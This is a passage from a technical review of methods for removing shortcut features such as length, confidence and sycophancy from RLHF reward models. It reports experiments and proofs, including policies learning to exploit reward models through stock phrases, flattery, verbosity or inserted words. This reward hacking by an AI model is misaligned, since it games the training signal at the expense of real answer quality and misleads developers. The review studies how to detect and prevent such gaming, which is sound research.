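| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 / −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 / 0.074 | 65.8% / 66.2% |

Calibration reversed the three Skywork models' preference for longer answers on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, it made four models that had almost no length preference favor longer solutions. Differences between prompts may explain these opposite errors. Harder mathematics problems probably have longer solutions with lower scores. The fitted curve would then slope downwards as length increases, and subtracting it would give long solutions a bonus.

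The effects on the chosen answers were smaller and less consistent. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points of accuracy on GSM8K, and both its win rate and Skywork-Qwen-8B's fell below 50%. But Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which had the largest reversal, had the highest win rate. A moderate preference for brevity may do little harm on open-ended requests, or the length-controlled win rate may not detect the harm. Lamparth and colleagues used only the standard strength of calibration, so a weaker setting might have worked better.

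This experiment did not measure off-target features, so where answers got worse, the cause could have been the new length preference or a shift to exploiting another feature. It shows that a policy trained on a calibrated score could still exploit length, by making answers longer or shorter depending on the prompts.

### A reward model retrained on its own exploits

Baldo and colleagues give the best evidence on what happens when developers find a policy's exploits, train the reward model against them and start again. Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties to the reward while the policy is training. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model than Lamparth and colleagues used, for 200 steps of 512 answers each.

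The policy had one of two tasks. In clinical counselling, it wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences. Baldo and colleagues used an external benchmark for each task to estimate true quality.

Training the policy on the reward model alone raised its reward throughout, but its scores on both benchmarks eventually fell. Its score on MindEval, a test of multi-turn mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Its creative writing score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

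During training, the share of the policies' counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all their stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A person comparing two answers would have little reason to object to either pattern, because neither would stand out in a single answer.

Dynalize looks for such habits every five steps. A language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns in the ones that training is reinforcing. It can add one new penalty each time, provided that the pattern appears under at least two prompts. A second language model checks every new answer against the active penalties, and the reward becomes

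reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty expires when no answer in a step triggers it. With this method, the counselling policy's final score was 3.80 and the writing policy's was 60.5, both higher than the best scores from training on the reward model alone.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. Baldo and colleagues also checked the policy trained without penalties for the penalized behaviours. More than 90% of its replies showed at least one, and the average was over four per reply. The Dynalize policy averaged fewer than two. But the "Okay" habit spread just as quickly under Dynalize until a penalty specifically covered it, so penalizing other behaviours had not prevented it.

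About half of Dynalize's advantage on MindEval comes from one of the benchmark's five scales, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated or formulaic phrases. The penalties target much the same faults. The advantage was 1.14 points on that scale and 0.19 on clinical accuracy.

Baldo and colleagues then used the list of exploits to repair the counselling reward model. They built new training pairs, each from two of the policy's answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer triggered none of the penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones. The retrained model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original.

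When a new policy was trained on the retrained reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Running Dynalize with the new reward model uncovered a mostly different list of penalties.

One would expect a different list if retraining had closed off the known exploits and the policy had found others. But the lists could also differ by chance, because the language model that compiles them is given only 32 of every 512 answers, and only at every fifth step. Baldo and colleagues did not repeat the run with the original reward model to see how much the list varies. They did use that model in a run with multi-turn conversations, which produced some of the same penalties as the first run. So some exploits recur when the reward model stays the same, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the new list.

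The way the preferred answers were chosen may have contributed to the result, because the original reward model had given all of them high scores. If that model also rewarded a fault that was not on the list, many of the preferred answers would have had that fault, and retraining would have reinforced it. Having psychologists choose the preferred answers would have avoided this problem.

We also don't know whether the second policy exploited weaknesses that retraining introduced or ones the original reward model already had. The first policy may not have used the later exploits because easier ones were available. Scoring the second policy's answers with the original reward model would help distinguish these cases. The retraining experiment covers only the counselling task, and its data and reward model are private, so other researchers can't repeat it exactly.

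### Corrections that held up under optimization

Several corrections have produced better policies, including ODIN, bias fitting and RRM, the method that moves answers between prompts. These results show that correcting a shortcut can be worthwhile even if some exploitation continues. They say little about where the policy went next, because most of the studies tracked only length and an overall judgement of quality:

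| Correction | Method of optimization | Features measured in the resulting answers |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | PPO, ReMax | Length |
| Calibration (original study) | DPO | Length |
| Bias fitting | Best-of-8, DPO, GRPO | Length |
| RRM | DPO, best-of-N | Length, a planted phrase |
| Erasing the length direction | Best-of-64 | Length |
| Fixed length penalty | GRPO | Length, confidence, sycophancy |
| Dynalize | Variant of GRPO | Behaviours discovered during training |
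| BiasReducer | Best-of-N, GRPO | Length, unnecessary verbosity, sycophancy |

A judge that favors confident answers would count it as an improvement if the policy switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. ODIN's small gain on TruthfulQA is therefore useful evidence, since a policy that had become much less truthful should have scored lower on that benchmark.

BiasReducer has the most informative positive results. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, adjust the weights of the reward head to reduce its dependence on several named features at once. They applied the method to RM-Mistral-7B and used the original and edited versions to select answers from two small policies. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the selected answers for quality on a ten-point scale and judged whether each was needlessly verbose. Each cell gives the result for the original reward model, then for the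 edited one:

| Policy | N | Quality | Needlessly verbose | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 / 4.97 | 65% / 55% | 246 / 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 / 4.85 | 64% / 55% | 253 / 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 / 4.97 | 65% / 59% | 265 / 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 / 4.39 | 70% / 57% | 263 / 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 / 4.58 | 72% / 57% | 263 / 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 / 4.49 | 74% / 62% | 267 / 225 |

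The edited model chose less verbose answers in every case, and their quality was never lower. The quality advantage was largest at N = 16 and nearly vanished with stronger selection, as might happen if selection had begun to exploit a different feature. But a version of BiasReducer that edits only one feature did not show this pattern, so the decline may well be noise.

Liu and colleagues also trained both policies with GRPO for 80 rounds and tested them on 100 new prompts:

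| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

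The original reward made Qwen's answers 57 words longer, and the edited reward made them only 11 words longer. With the edited reward, Llama's answers became 10 words shorter. Both policies stayed close to their starting length, unlike the one that Lamparth and colleagues trained with λ = 8. These runs are a better test of weakening a preference for length without replacing it with a strong preference for brevity, and the quality ratings show no sign of harm.

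The test was not very demanding, however. Training on the original reward had not lowered quality for either policy, so optimization had not reached the point where the uncorrected reward model failed. In Baldo and colleagues' runs, the benchmark scores also rose before they fell. The samples are also small, and Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If each prompt had one answer, the difference in sycophancy for Llama is 11 answers versus 3.

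BiasReducer can edit all the reported features, so the results show that the targeted features stayed corrected but not whether other shortcuts changed. The judge was also instructed to mark unsupported confidence, but the published results omit this rating. Unsupported confidence is the closest match to the problem that Lamparth and colleagues found with the same Llama policy.

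## Does it help to remove several features at once, or features nobody has named?

If a policy can switch to sounding confident once length no longer raises the reward, the obvious remedy is to correct for both length and confidence. A developer could remove all the known shortcuts together, but no list of them will be complete. Some researchers therefore try to separate quality from all other features without specifying what those features are.

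### Correcting several named features

BiasReducer, whose edited reward kept policies close to their starting length, works from a list of seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Like null-space projection just before the reward head, it amounts to a change in the head's weights. Liu and colleagues build the correction in four steps:

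1. They train a small encoder on about 54,000 comparisons. Its input is the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers, and it has one output for each feature. The length output, for example, has to follow the difference in word count and to rise when a language model lengthens an answer. An extra output absorbs whatever the rewrites have in common, so that the rewriter's style doesn't pass for a feature.
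2. For each feature, they compute C, the covariance between the hidden state and the encoder's output for that feature. C is the direction in which hidden states tend to move as the feature increases.
3. They subtract some of the part of the reward weights w that lies along C.
4. For each new dataset, they rank the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. One version of BiasReducer applies only the top-ranked edit, and the other combines up to four.

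The edit in the third step is

new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

Removing a feature at strength λ multiplies the covariance between the score and the feature's output by 1 − λ. A strength of λ = 1 reduces the covariance to zero, and λ = 1.5 reverses its sign and halves its size. Liu and colleagues allow strengths up to 2 and choose the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out ordinary comparisons by more than two points.

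They tested five reward models on three sets of pairs. RM-Bench-Hard is the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the better formatting. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people rejected the longer answer. The fine-tuning columns show two alternatives that continue training the same reward models, one on answers moved between prompts (as in RRM) and one on rewrites of the listed features:

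| Test | Original | Fine-tuned, moved answers | Fine-tuned, rewrites | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

On the three tests, the first edit gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, and the others together added 2.1, 2.3 and 0.9. One well-chosen edit therefore provided 74% to 88% of the gain. Raising the limit from two edits to six changed the averages by less than a point.

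Adding an edit could also make a model worse. On Arena-StyleConflict, InternLM2-7B gained 16.3 points from one edit but only 7.1 from two, and needed four to do better than it had with one. The two-point limit on lost accuracy applies to all the edits together, so BiasReducer sometimes weakens an earlier edit to make room for the next. That may explain the smaller gain from two edits, although a loss of accidental support would produce the same pattern.

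On held-out data, the correlation between an encoder output and the feature it represents averaged 0.55, so an edit aimed at confidence may remove much more than confidence. C pools answers to different prompts, which can hide or exaggerate a preference among answers to the same prompt. Computing C from differences between two answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem, but when Liu and colleagues tried that, the single edit's average gain on Arena-StyleConflict fell from 15.7 points to −0.8.

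Three of JudgeBiasBench's seven subsets (appeals to authority, sentiment and concreteness) test features that are not on BiasReducer's list. Results on those subsets would show whether correcting the listed features had made the models rely more on unlisted ones, but Liu and colleagues publish only the average over all seven subsets.

### Would reversing a preference score just as well?

In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but human voters preferred the shorter one. A model that always picked the shorter answer would therefore score 100%, whatever the answers said. This means the test rewards any shift towards shorter answers, whether the shift removes a preference for length or replaces it with a preference for brevity.

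Some of BiasReducer's gains came from edits stronger than removal. For Qwen3-1.7B, the selected feature was length. Removing the length direction exactly (λ = 1) raised accuracy from 22.9% to 26.9%. The method chose a stronger edit, which gave that direction a negative weight and raised accuracy to 39.3%. About three quarters of the total gain came from the negative weight.

The test can't show whether the edited models prefer short answers, because it contains no pairs in which people preferred the longer answer. The average model still picked the longer answer in about half of the pairs, so the original preference for longer answers may have been partly outside the direction C, and a stronger edit along C may have compensated for that part.

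A test with a planted shortcut can make a model that relies on the shortcut look robust. For one version of the training data in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80% of the pairs. In 70% of those pairs, the phrase was on the rejected answer. An ordinary reward model trained on these data scored 82.3% on normal test pairs. When the researchers added the phrase to every rejected test answer, which they intended as an attack, the score rose to 90.7%, presumably because the model had learned to penalize the phrase.

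BiasReducer's accuracy limit partly protects against overcorrection, since a model with a strong preference for short answers would do badly on ordinary comparisons. The limit can also prevent full removal of a feature. For GRM-8B, full removal of the selected feature would have raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 22.0 points, but the method selected a weaker edit that raised it by 8.4. Under the selection rule, full removal must have lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than two points, so the feature carried some information that helped the model there.

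### Starting from mistakes instead of features

A developer may know which answers fool a reward model without knowing which feature is responsible. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) starts from those answers. It also introduces RewardHackBench, the benchmark on which He and colleagues tested their targeted pairs. The benchmark contains 1,203 pairs of good and misleading answers covering 13 kinds of fault, eight of them from law and compliance. A misleading legal answer might cite an invented case or drop the words "in most cases" from a claim that needs them. The good and misleading legal answers have nearly equal average lengths, so correcting for length would help little. One three-billion-parameter reward model chose the properly hedged legal answer only 21% of the time.

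For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four legal faults that the model handles worst. It takes about 20 training pairs for each fault, keeps those on which the model preferred the misleading answer, and averages the differences between the two hidden states. The resulting directions span a subspace, and HARVE subtracts the part of the reward weights that lies in it:

new w = w − α × (part of w in the subspace)

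These directions rest on very little data. On average about nine pairs per fault fooled the model, and in some cases only three did.

The table shows averages over eight reward models, calculated from the published results. The fine-tuned models trained on the same benchmark pairs, mixed with five times as many ordinary comparisons:

| Pairs | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted faults | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
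| Other faults | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |

HARVE did much better than fine-tuning on the faults it targeted, but worse on the rest. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning pairs included examples of the other legal faults. The paper's text says HARVE improved accuracy on untargeted faults for all eight models, but the published figures show a decline for three.

The general-purpose part of the benchmark is a fairer test of transfer, since HARVE used none of it for its directions. There, HARVE raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 72.5% on answers that address the wrong question, but lowered it from 79.8% to 78.7% on polished answers that contain errors. HARVE also improved accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, but Liu and colleagues consulted RM-Bench when they chose α.

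Every chosen α was above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50, so HARVE reversed the model's preference along these directions in all eight cases. Reversing the preference is easier to defend here than for length, because an invented citation is a real fault that a reward model should penalize. But the directions overlapped with a general style direction, which Liu and colleagues found by comparing long answers with short ones. The reversal may therefore also penalize elaborate answers that contain no fault, which would fit the small loss on polished answers.

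To find out which part of each direction mattered, Liu and colleagues split it into the component along the style direction and the remainder. Removing only the style component lowered accuracy on targeted faults by 0.8 points, and removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3. Removing the full directions raised it by 16.7, much more than the two separate effects combined. They infer that the misleading features interact.

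A simpler explanation is that accuracy changes only when the leading answer changes. Suppose a misleading answer leads by one point, with 0.4 coming from style and 0.6 from the remainder. At α = 1.25, removing the style part lowers its lead by 0.5 and removing the remainder lowers it by 0.75, so the misleading answer stays ahead in either case. Removing both lowers it by 1.25, which puts the good answer ahead by 0.25. Accuracy improves only when both parts are removed, even though their effects on the score simply add up.

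The same arithmetic applies to separate shortcuts, which is a good reason to remove several at once. If length and confidence both favour a bad answer, correcting only one might change nothing. HARVE's comparison doesn't test this directly, because it splits each direction into two parts instead of comparing the correction of one fault with the correction of several. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not optimize any policy against the edited models.

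### How much does naming the feature help?

The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* is called DIR. It needs a label for the unwanted feature in every training pair, such as whether the preferred answer is the longer one. A small classifier learns to predict this label from the difference between the two answers' hidden states, and the reward model receives a penalty for making the prediction possible:

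penalty = average log probability of each pair's own label − average log probability of all the labels in the batch

If half the pairs have each label and the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.1. If the classifier can only guess, the penalty is zero. Unlike ODIN's correlation, this penalty can detect non-linear relations. It estimates an upper limit on the mutual information between the hidden states and the label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

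DIR only slightly reduced the relation between length and score on RM-Bench, but it did better on planted shortcuts. The most useful comparison is with InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the hidden state and keeps what helps to predict preferences. InfoRM needs no feature labels. When the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared in 80% of the training pairs, usually on the preferred answer, the reward models had these accuracies:

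| Reward model | Normal test pairs | Phrase added to every rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| InfoRM (feature not named) | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| DIR (feature named) | 87.2% | 86.2% |

InfoRM used no information about the phrase and still achieved about two thirds of DIR's improvement on the altered pairs, so naming the feature helped, but less than one might expect. A fixed phrase is an easy case, though, because compression can discard it without losing any of the answer's content, while length and confidence are harder to separate from content.

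The researchers also planted a preference for formatting in UltraFeedback. The ordinary model chose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.0% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 51.2%. On RewardBench, DIR was 6 to 9 points more accurate than the ordinary model in three of the four parts and 5 points less accurate in the other. These results suggest better judgement on new prompts, but the runs may vary a lot. In the experiment's other control, dropping the planted pairs, about 2% of the data, lowered accuracy in all four parts by 4 to 8 points, which is more than I would expect from so small a change.

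The length-corrected version of DIR also produced better policies. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against it with PPO averaged 66.2% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for one trained against the ordinary reward model. But more than three quarters of the difference came from TriviaQA, where the ordinary reward model's policy did unusually badly. On a second policy, the gain was 3.6 points and came from most of the benchmarks.

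### Separating quality without a name

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* goes further than InfoRM and divides the hidden state in two. In its method, CausalRM, an encoder turns the hidden state into a causal part and a non-causal part, and the reward head sees only the causal part. Training combines four pressures:

- The causal part has to predict which answer people preferred.
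- Both parts together have to contain enough information to reconstruct the original hidden state.
- A penalty on each part limits how much information it carries.
- A second head, called the adversarial head, learns to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make that impossible.

Gradient reversal produces the last effect. It flips the sign of the adversarial head's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so an update that would have made the head's prediction easier makes it harder.

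This method uses the preference label instead of a named feature. The causal part is meant to hold whatever predicts preference, and the non-causal part holds the rest. This is an odd way to remove a shortcut, because a shortcut also predicts preference in the training data. If the preferred answers are usually longer, the adversarial head can use any length information in the non-causal part, so training pushes the encoder to remove it from there, and it may well end up in the causal part.

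A small example shows that all four pressures can be satisfied while the shortcut remains. Suppose quality and style are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and people's choices follow 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × style. The encoder could form two new numbers:

causal part = 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × style

non-causal part = −0.6 × quality + 0.8 × style

The two new numbers are uncorrelated with each other and have the same mean and standard deviation as quality and style. If quality and style are normally distributed, the new numbers are also independent. Together they determine quality and style exactly. The causal part predicts preferences as well as possible, and the adversarial head can learn nothing from the non-causal part, but the reward still gives style a weight of 0.6.

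A second set of comparisons, from people who ignore style, would rule this solution out, because their choices would depend only on quality and so reveal the style in the causal part. Without such evidence, the developer needs further assumptions, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* acknowledges.

CausalRM's results are better than this argument would lead one to expect. The researchers trained reward models on mathematics problems and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, then tested them on datasets absent from training:

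| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, unfamiliar | Dialogue, familiar | Dialogue, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% |

CausalRM gained 2.6 points on the unfamiliar datasets in both domains, compared with 2.2 and 1.7 on the familiar ones. Most corrections in this field lack such direct evidence of better judgement on new data. In dialogue, however, nearly three quarters of the gain came from TruthfulQA, and accuracy hardly changed on MT-Bench and SHP, two other collections of comparisons. Since the gain was nearly as large on familiar data, CausalRM may simply be a better way to train a reward model.

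The researchers also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time, they added it to preferred and rejected answers alike with 30% probability. Compared with models trained and tested on clean data, the ordinary model lost 11.4 points on the familiar dialogues, InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM lost 1.7. As in the DIR experiment, compression accounts for most of the protection. CausalRM's objective doesn't require the model to leave out a phrase this predictive, so the result probably depends on details of training and may not carry over to subtler features.

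The test is milder than it sounds. If the phrase is added to each answer independently, only 42% of the pairs have it on exactly one answer, and in half of those it is on the preferred one. The phrase therefore misleads in about a fifth of the pairs.

CausalRM's mathematics policies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers could check the final answers and did not need a language model to judge them. They optimized a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO against each reward model and tested it on unfamiliar problems:

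| Reward used in training | Accuracy of the policy's final answers |
|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 89.6% |

CausalRM's policy was 6.5 points more accurate than the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. InfoRM's policy collapsed, even though InfoRM had ranked the unfamiliar pairs almost as accurately as the ordinary reward model (82.5% compared with 83.0%). During training, InfoRM's scores for the policy's answers kept rising while the accuracy of those answers fell. InfoRM still had a flaw that the policy could exploit, despite having resisted a planted phrase and done well on a fixed test set.

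InfoRM did not collapse in the DIR experiments, where the policy trained with it did about as well as the one trained with an ordinary reward model. The failure may therefore depend on the task or the training settings. But CausalRM extends InfoRM's approach and has been tested in only a few policy-training runs, so a policy could still find a weakness in it that nobody has named.

Developers would also find it harder to check what CausalRM has removed. The researchers measured its sensitivity to length by grouping preferred solutions of similar length and averaging the scores in each group. CausalRM's averages were almost the same at every length, while the other models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. But these averages pool easy problems with hard ones, so they can mislead in the same way as pooled correlations.

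### Leaving the feature in and refitting the reward

Every method described so far is meant to fix the reward model before the policy starts to exploit it. A developer can instead leave the feature in and refit the reward model to new comparisons as the policy changes.

Suppose answer quality peaks at 200 tokens and is one point lower at both 100 and 300. In comparisons between answers of 100 and 200 tokens, the longer ones are better by a point, so a reward model fitted to those comparisons will keep rewarding length past 200. A policy trained on that reward lengthens its answers to 300 tokens. If people then compare the policy's new answers, of 200 and 300 tokens, they prefer the shorter ones. Refitting the reward model to these comparisons changes the slope from +1 to −1 point per 100 tokens, which removes the reward for padding. Length stays in the reward throughout, so the model can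 still use it where it helps predict quality.

Refitting doesn't require a list of shortcuts, because the policy's own answers show which ones matter. But the annotators who compare those answers have to be able to see the problem. If they also overvalue long answers, or miss a habit that is only obvious across many answers, the new labels will contain the same mistake. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model only once, and without independent judgements of the policy's answers. Frequent refitting with such judgements would be a stronger remedy, but the developer would have to keep paying for new comparisons as long as the policy kept changing.

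## Which tests can tell a removed shortcut from a relocated one?

Correcting a reward for length usually lowers the correlation between score and length, but this can happen whether the policy trained on the corrected reward gets better, gets worse or starts to exploit something else. To tell these cases apart, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the corrected reward. Both start from the same policy and have the same KL penalty.

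### Classifying the outcomes

The classification depends on the change in true reward and the drift in off-target features. True reward is the average quality of the policy's answers, and drift is the change in how much of each off-target feature those answers contain.

Suppose a developer removes a preference for length from the reward model of a cooking assistant. The true reward is the share of recipes that work, and the only off-target feature is praise for the user. With the original reward, 70% of the policy's recipes work and 20% of its answers open with praise. The corrected reward could lead to any of these results:

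| Outcome | Recipes that work | Answers with praise | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 76% | 20% | Replaces padding with oven temperatures |
| Contaminated success | 76% | 50% | Adds oven temperatures but also flatters more users |
| Neutral substitution | 70% | 50% | Replaces padding with praise |
| Harmful substitution | 62% | 50% | Replaces useful steps with praise |
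| Overcorrection | 62% | 20% | Leaves out steps to keep recipes short |
| No effect | 70% | 20% | Writes much as before, because length had hardly influenced it |

The labels depend on which features the developer measures. If the developer had not counted praise, the contaminated success would look like a clean one, and the harmful substitution would look like overcorrection. A decrease also counts as drift, so a policy whose recipes improved while its praise fell to 5% would be a "contaminated" success. The definitions leave out the target feature, length, so a developer should check separately that the policy has stopped exploiting it.

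When true reward falls without drift, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with weaker corrections. If removing half of the preference for length raises the share of working recipes to 74%, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction leaves the share below 70%, length may have carried information about quality. But their worked example shows that the share could also stay low because the starting policy's longer answers happen to be better, even if length itself has no value.

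The outcome can also depend on the audit data used to fit the correction. In one simulation, the score contained both length and the square of length, so the estimated slope depended on which lengths the audit data covered. With answers of average length, the estimate was 1.0, and subtracting it caused harmful substitution. With much shorter answers, the estimate was −1.4, so subtracting it increased the reward for length and happened to produce a contaminated success.

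### Why audit scores are not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on audit data alone can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit answer.

The proof uses four starting policies and keeps everything else the same. Each answer has a length, an amount of praise and a quality, all measured in standard deviations. The original score is the sum of the three, the corrected score is praise plus quality, and the true reward is quality alone. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit data, but they occur together in different ways in each policy's answers. With β = 1, removing length from the score changes a policy's average praise by minus the correlation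 between length and praise, and its average quality by minus the correlation between length and quality:

| Starting policy | Correlation of length and praise | Correlation of length and quality | Change in praise | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
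| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The original proof has a correlation of +0.5 between length and praise for policies B and C, so its example of substitution is a fall in praise. Reversing the sign leaves the argument intact and fits the usual meaning of the word.)

Each audit answer's features, scores and true reward are the same in all four cases, so any number computed from the audit data is the same too. Knowing the true reward doesn't help because the audit data doesn't show which answers each policy tends to write.

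Ranking accuracy also misses changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every gap between scores, the rankings stay the same, but a policy trained on those scores behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled. The policy stays closer to its starting point, which a developer could mistake for a successful correction. Reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction would reveal the change.

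The proof also requires the audit data to differ from the starting policy's own answers. If the audit answers come from that policy, a developer can weight each one by exp(score/β) to estimate what the optimized policy would write. This estimate is unreliable for rare features. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that raises its score by one point, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy would use the phrase in about 96% of its answers, but there is a 61% chance that none of 500 audit answers contains it.

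The theorem shows that audit scores can mislead, but not how often they do. There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite Ivison and co-authors (2024), who found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. Similarly, InfoRM ranked unfamiliar mathematics answers accurately, but the policy trained with it collapsed. But these comparisons are between differently trained reward models, so they don't show how often audit scores are wrong about a correction to a single model.

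Clean success is also very rare under the strict definitions. In the example above, it requires a correlation of exactly zero between length and praise, because any other correlation causes some drift. In practice, drift matters only if it is large.

### What policy-induced data add

In a second theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can always identify the outcome from both optimized policies' answers, the true reward of those answers, and measurements of every off-target feature. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by averages over these answers. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of the definitions, but it gives developers a list of what they have to measure before they claim success.

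Averages from real samples are noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change as drift only if it is larger than its margin of error. This means drift is more likely to go undetected in a small study. Suppose flattery rises from 6% to 12% of answers. With 100 answers from each policy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the 6-point increase would not count as drift. With 1,000 answers from each, the margin is about 2.5 points, so the increase would count.

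A better rule is to decide in advance how much drift is acceptable and require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. A small study would then be inconclusive instead of favourable. Testing many features creates the opposite problem, because with 20 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lamparth and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because they would rather not miss a substitution.

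### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish successful mitigation:

- Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not measure drift across a stated list of off-target features.
- The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction changed the true reward of a policy's answers.

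The five papers do not necessarily describe five failed methods. In Bu and colleagues' paper, the length-balanced baseline had the problem, and the paper's own method did better. Lamparth and colleagues measured the declines for Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' erasure in their own tests, where erasure still improved the results for four of five reward models. Any of the 12 papers that report better policies might describe a clean success, a contaminated success or even a harmful substitution, if the judge that rated the answers favoured the new shortcut.

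### What RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench can show

RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench both use fixed answers, so the first theorem applies to both. RewardBench 2 mostly measures how often a reward model picks the one good answer out of four. RM-Bench's hard pairs test whether style still misleads the model, and its style-matched pairs test whether the model has become better at judging content. Neither benchmark shows what a policy would write after optimization. Adding a set of flattering answers would broaden either benchmark, but it would still be audit data.

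AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena evaluate a policy's own answers, so they can estimate the change in true reward. But as Lamparth and colleagues point out, they don't report drift in off-target features. They therefore can't distinguish a clean success from a contaminated one, or substitution from overcorrection.

RewardBench 2 also contains shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns, such as a minimum number of list items, and write each one as a short test that returns true or false. They kept the patterns that predicted which answers were preferred in one part of the benchmark and again in a separate part.

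In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features such as length and formatting, and these mostly marked the rejected answers. Markdown headings were informative in the Factuality subset. In Safety, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. Only the subset on following precise instructions had no significant patterns among the 95 candidates.

Removing a shortcut can therefore lower a reward model's accuracy on such a benchmark. Suppose the wrong answer is the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs. A reward model that scores answers only by length, favouring shorter ones, gets 80% of the pairs right. Removing this bias lowers its accuracy to 50%, although it is no worse at judging content. If the bias had favoured longer answers, removing it would have raised accuracy from 20% to 50% without making the model any better at judging content.

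This may help explain why AllenAI-Llama-8B lost accuracy on RewardBench 2 after Fein and colleagues' erasure, which made the model's scores rise more steeply with length. A steeper rise would lower accuracy wherever the wrong answers tend to be longer, but we would need the scores for each subset to check this. Ravuru and Srivastava examined the benchmark's data but did not test any reward models on it.

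A model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One pattern in the data multiplied the odds of a label by ten, but editing it out of the sentences did not shift either classifier's predictions enough to count as reliance. Three other patterns influenced one classifier but not the other. A developer therefore has to check each reward model separately, by editing the feature and measuring how the score changes.

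### A test protocol

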